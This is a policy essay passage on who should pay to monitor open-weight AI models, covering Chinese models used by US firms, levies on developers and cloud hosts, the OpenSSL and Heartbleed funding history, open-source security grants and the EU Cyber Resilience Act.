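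Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of them helps to handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb has paid no Chinese developer, and Alibaba presumably sees none of the conversations. DoorDash has paid none either, although it has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a model from China's Moonshot AI, but this became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. Until then, Cursor customers who heard about a fault in Moonshot's model had no reason to think it might affect them.

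The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and chose three companies as illustrations, so their report can't show how common such use is. Broader figures are rough proxies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading repository. But a company may download a model once and use it millions of times, while an automated test may download the same model every night. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls adoption "inherently hard" to measure.

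Modified copies make tracking even harder. The Hugging Face repository holds more than 113,000 models built or adapted from Qwen, according to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*. Any of them might have inherited a fault from the original.

### What a levy on developers can still reach

A levy can cover developers that release their models' weights but also sell access, as Alibaba and DeepSeek do, but splitting it in proportion to revenue undercharges them. Suppose two developers' models do the same amount of work. One developer sells all access to its model and earns $10 billion. The other releases its weights, so most of the work happens on other companies' computers, and it earns $1 billion. If they split a $20 million levy by revenue, the first pays about $18.2 million and the second $1.8 million.

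A foreign developer may pay nothing. New York can threaten to keep a developer out of the state, but that has little effect on a company with no customers there. The state could forbid local companies to use the developer's models, but that would penalize them for the developer's debt.

This gap may narrow. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House committees, and a government could charge a levy on any licence fee. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicts that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. However, the copies that companies already have would keep working, and could still make errors such as getting a drug dose wrong.

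### Charging hosts and cloud companies

A repository such as Hugging Face stores models for people to download, while a cloud company rents out the computers that run them. New York's RAISE Act exempts companies that only host other people's models, but another law could require either kind of company to pay for monitoring.

Charging a fee for each download from a repository would be a mistake. A student whose badly written script repeatedly downloads the same files might owe more than Airbnb, and one company could pay for a single download and then pass copies to everyone else.

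Operators of software registries have been working on a similar problem. Programmers get much of their reusable code free from public registries such as PyPI and Maven Central. In September 2025, several operators complained that only a few vendors and non-profits pay for these services, according to IT Brew's *Stewards of public open source infrastructure say it's time to change* (2025). Some of the heaviest users are businesses, and the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* describes companies that use the registries to distribute software that works only with their paid products. Downloads reached nearly 10 trillion in 2025, according to the Rust Foundation (2026).

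*Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, proposes charging commercial users while keeping access free for individuals. According to Sonatype's *Walking the Walk on Package Registry Sustainability*, registry operators formed a working group on funding in May 2026, but the group does not plan to impose one funding model on every registry. A repository of AI models could also charge its heaviest commercial users. The income could pay for storing models and displaying warnings about them, but the repository's operator still wouldn't know what happened to a model after it was downloaded.

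Cloud companies are easier to charge because they already bill for use. A company that sells ready-made access to an open-weight model knows which model ran and for how long. In the earlier example, four developers funded a $20 million office by paying 0.02% of their revenue. At that rate, a cloud company that earned $2 billion from running open-weight models would pay $400,000, wherever the models were developed.

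The charge would need a narrow base. A charge on all rented computing would also fall on weather forecasters, and one that covered resold closed models could apply to the same sale twice. Even a narrow charge would miss some use, because a customer who rents a bare machine can install any model without telling the cloud company, and a hospital with its own servers doesn't need a cloud company.

### Deployers' checks and public tests

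Deployers can check an open-weight model whether or not anyone sold it to them, and in some ways they can check it better than a closed one. The twelve hospitals would hold all the logs, and the model could not be updated without their knowledge. If a child got the wrong dose, an investigator could run the exact version that suggested it. With a closed model, the developer might already have withdrawn that version. But the hospitals would have no supplier to collect their reports, so each would again see only its own one odd dose a month.

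A deployer also has to know which model it has. The House chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

Checks by deployers do not work when the deployer means harm. The House committees warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If a criminal runs that model at home, no developer is watching, and the criminal will not report the results. Changing who pays for monitoring would not fix this, so money for monitoring such misuse is better spent on detecting attacks against banks and hospitals.

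A government institute can download an open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission, whereas METR had to accept OpenAI's terms. NIST has already judged the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Open-source software can be widely relied on but poorly funded, because nobody has to pay for it. OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. By 2014 many of the largest technology companies relied on it, yet the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time employee, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants pledge millions to help prevent another Heartbleed*. It also sold support and consulting, which brought in less than $1 million a year.

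On 7 April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. It had been in OpenSSL for about two years.

Within weeks, thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to a new Core Infrastructure Initiative, or $3.9 million in all, according to Digital Trends. Five more had joined by late May, the Linux Foundation (2014) announced, and eWEEK's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* put the total at $5.4 million. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, according to Domain-b's *Open SSL Project receives funding from the new Core Infrastructure Initiative* (2014), and for an outside audit of the code.

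Any of these companies could have afforded $100,000 a year before Heartbleed. They were in the same position as the ten developers in the earlier example, and they formed a club only after the damage from Heartbleed helped bring them together.

OpenSSL no longer depends on donations. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) reports that all its 2025 revenue came from commercial support contracts. It can limit this support to paying customers, while the public gets the improved code free. A widely used open-weight model could support a similar business, though that business would study its customers' problems rather than harm to other people.

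### Three sources of money for open-source security

Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, began in February 2022 with $5 million from Google and Microsoft, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*. It gives grants to important open-source projects, often to hire a security engineer or pay for an audit. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency uses public money to commission specific work. AI companies have become large donors too. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF will manage.

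| Payer | Sum | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega (funded by Amazon, Google and Microsoft), 2024 | Nearly $4.5 million in grants | Security staff at ten organisations, plus audits; one grantee scanned over 9,000 packages and reported 75 bugs, 30 of them severe |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, work on FreeBSD, August 2024 to December 2025 | €686,400 | More secure and automated ways of building the software, and better lists of its components |
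| Seven AI and technology companies, March 2026 | $12.5 million | Help for projects that receive large numbers of AI-generated security reports |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4 million in cash and up to $100 million in credits | Searches for flaws with its Mythos model, and support for the people who fix them |

FreeBSD, a free operating system, allows a closer comparison because two of these funders paid for work on it. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a $137,500 grant for two audits. The first audit found critical flaws, including some that could let an attacker break out of a virtual machine and take over the computer running it. FreeBSD's security team issued fixes. The German funding paid for upkeep, according to the FreeBSD Foundation (2025). Upkeep may prevent more flaws than an audit finds, but its results are harder to count.

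A fund run by GitHub, which hosts software projects, has published unusually detailed results. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that the fund gave $1.38 million to 138 projects, an average of $10,000 each. The projects published 191 new entries in the CVE registry of software flaws and dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys. It is unclear how much of this was due to the funding, because GitHub reports no comparison with similar projects that got no money, some of which may have fixed flaws anyway. None of the funders has shown how many attacks its money prevented.

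The AI companies are partly paying for a problem their products created. OpenSSL's team used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and was getting about 70 by August 2026, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). If each takes two hours to assess, the work has grown from 18 hours a month to 140, close to a full-time job. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Banks told one security company that they had used AI to find flaws but were not equipped to fix them.

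Credits for AI models increase the number of findings more easily than the number of people who can deal with them. Anthropic's credits could be worth 25 times its cash gifts. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. The gift to Apache was large compared with its budget of nearly $3 million a year, reported in Apache Software Foundation's *FY2026 Annual Report*. But Apache can't safely hire permanent staff with money that may not come again. Anthropic later announced a $35 million fund for open source, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. When the March donations were announced, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said grants alone would not solve the problem.

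An open-weight model is also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a line of code without affecting the rest of the program, but retraining a model to stop one mistake may change its other answers. Every deployer would have to test the new version, and the thousands of adapted copies would keep the fault until somebody replaced them.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's two levels of duty

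The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 tries to make the companies that profit from software responsible for its security. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, which include companies that sell software or devices containing it. A manufacturer must design its product securely, handle flaws throughout a support period that is normally at least five years, and report flaws that attackers are exploiting. It must also check the free components it builds in, tell whoever maintains a component about any flaw it finds there, and share any fix it has written. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Act, the reporting duties start in September 2026 and most of the others in December 2027.

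"Open-source software stewards" have lighter duties. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular free software intended for commercial use, as a software foundation might. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop, but the authorities can't fine them. Volunteers who only contribute code to other people's projects have no duties under the Act.

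The manufacturer's duties would suit a company that sells a product built on an open-weight model. The seller of the prescribing assistant could not blame a free model for a wrong dose. The seller would have to test the model, tell the model's developer about the confusion between pounds and kilograms, and share its own fix.

The steward category is a poor fit for a model repository. A foundation knows its software well and can often repair it, while a repository's operator may host millions of models that it neither wrote nor understands. The Act reflects this difference, since hosting free software in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it to the market. Lawmakers could give repository operators a short list of duties of their own that would cost much less than testing every model, such as accepting fault reports, showing confirmed warnings on a model's page, giving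 each version a permanent number and alerting registered users.

A large developer should not be treated as a steward just because it gives its model weights away. Alibaba, for example, may release Qwen for free to attract customers to its cloud services, which would make it more like a manufacturer than a charity.

The Act also leaves largely open who should pay. It requires a manufacturer to check a free component but not to pay the people who maintain it, so many manufacturers can still rely on one unpaid programmer. The Act covers security, so a model that recommends twice the correct dose of a drug may still comply.

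### Whether to exempt open release

Charging a fee for releasing open models could stop some releases. If a university published 20 models a year and had to pay $10,000 to register each one, it would owe $200,000 a year and might well stop publishing them. Outsiders would then have fewer models they could examine without a company's consent, which would make monitoring harder. Open-source groups raised a similar objection to the first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act, and lawmakers added the steward category partly in response. Most of the Act's duties have not begun, so it is too early to tell whether the change protected open-source projects.

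Exempting open models from everything also has a cost, which would fall on the developers of closed models. If open models took up 30% of a public monitor's work but brought in no money, closed developers would pay an extra $6 million of a $20 million budget, or $120 million of a $400 million one, to monitor their competitors' products.

Exempting open models from monitoring duties would do more harm than exempting them from the levy. In the earlier example, an assistant cost $2.50 per prescription to run and another $1 to monitor. If the duty to monitor applied only to closed models, a hospital could save that dollar by switching to an open one that was no safer. A levy of 0.02% would hardly affect the hospital's choice.

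The two objections conflict less if the charge falls on commercial use rather than publication. The university would pay nothing to release its model. A cloud company that sold access to the model would pay the same rate as the developer of a closed one, and a company that built the model into a medical product would have to monitor the product. At a rate of 0.02%, a customer that spent $1 million a year on hosted open models would pay at most $200 more, and even a $400 million monitor would add no more than $4,000. Neither amount is likely to stop anyone from using open models. Taxpayers would still have to cover the models people run on their own machines, including the cost of investigating a fault that twelve hospitals had each noticed once.
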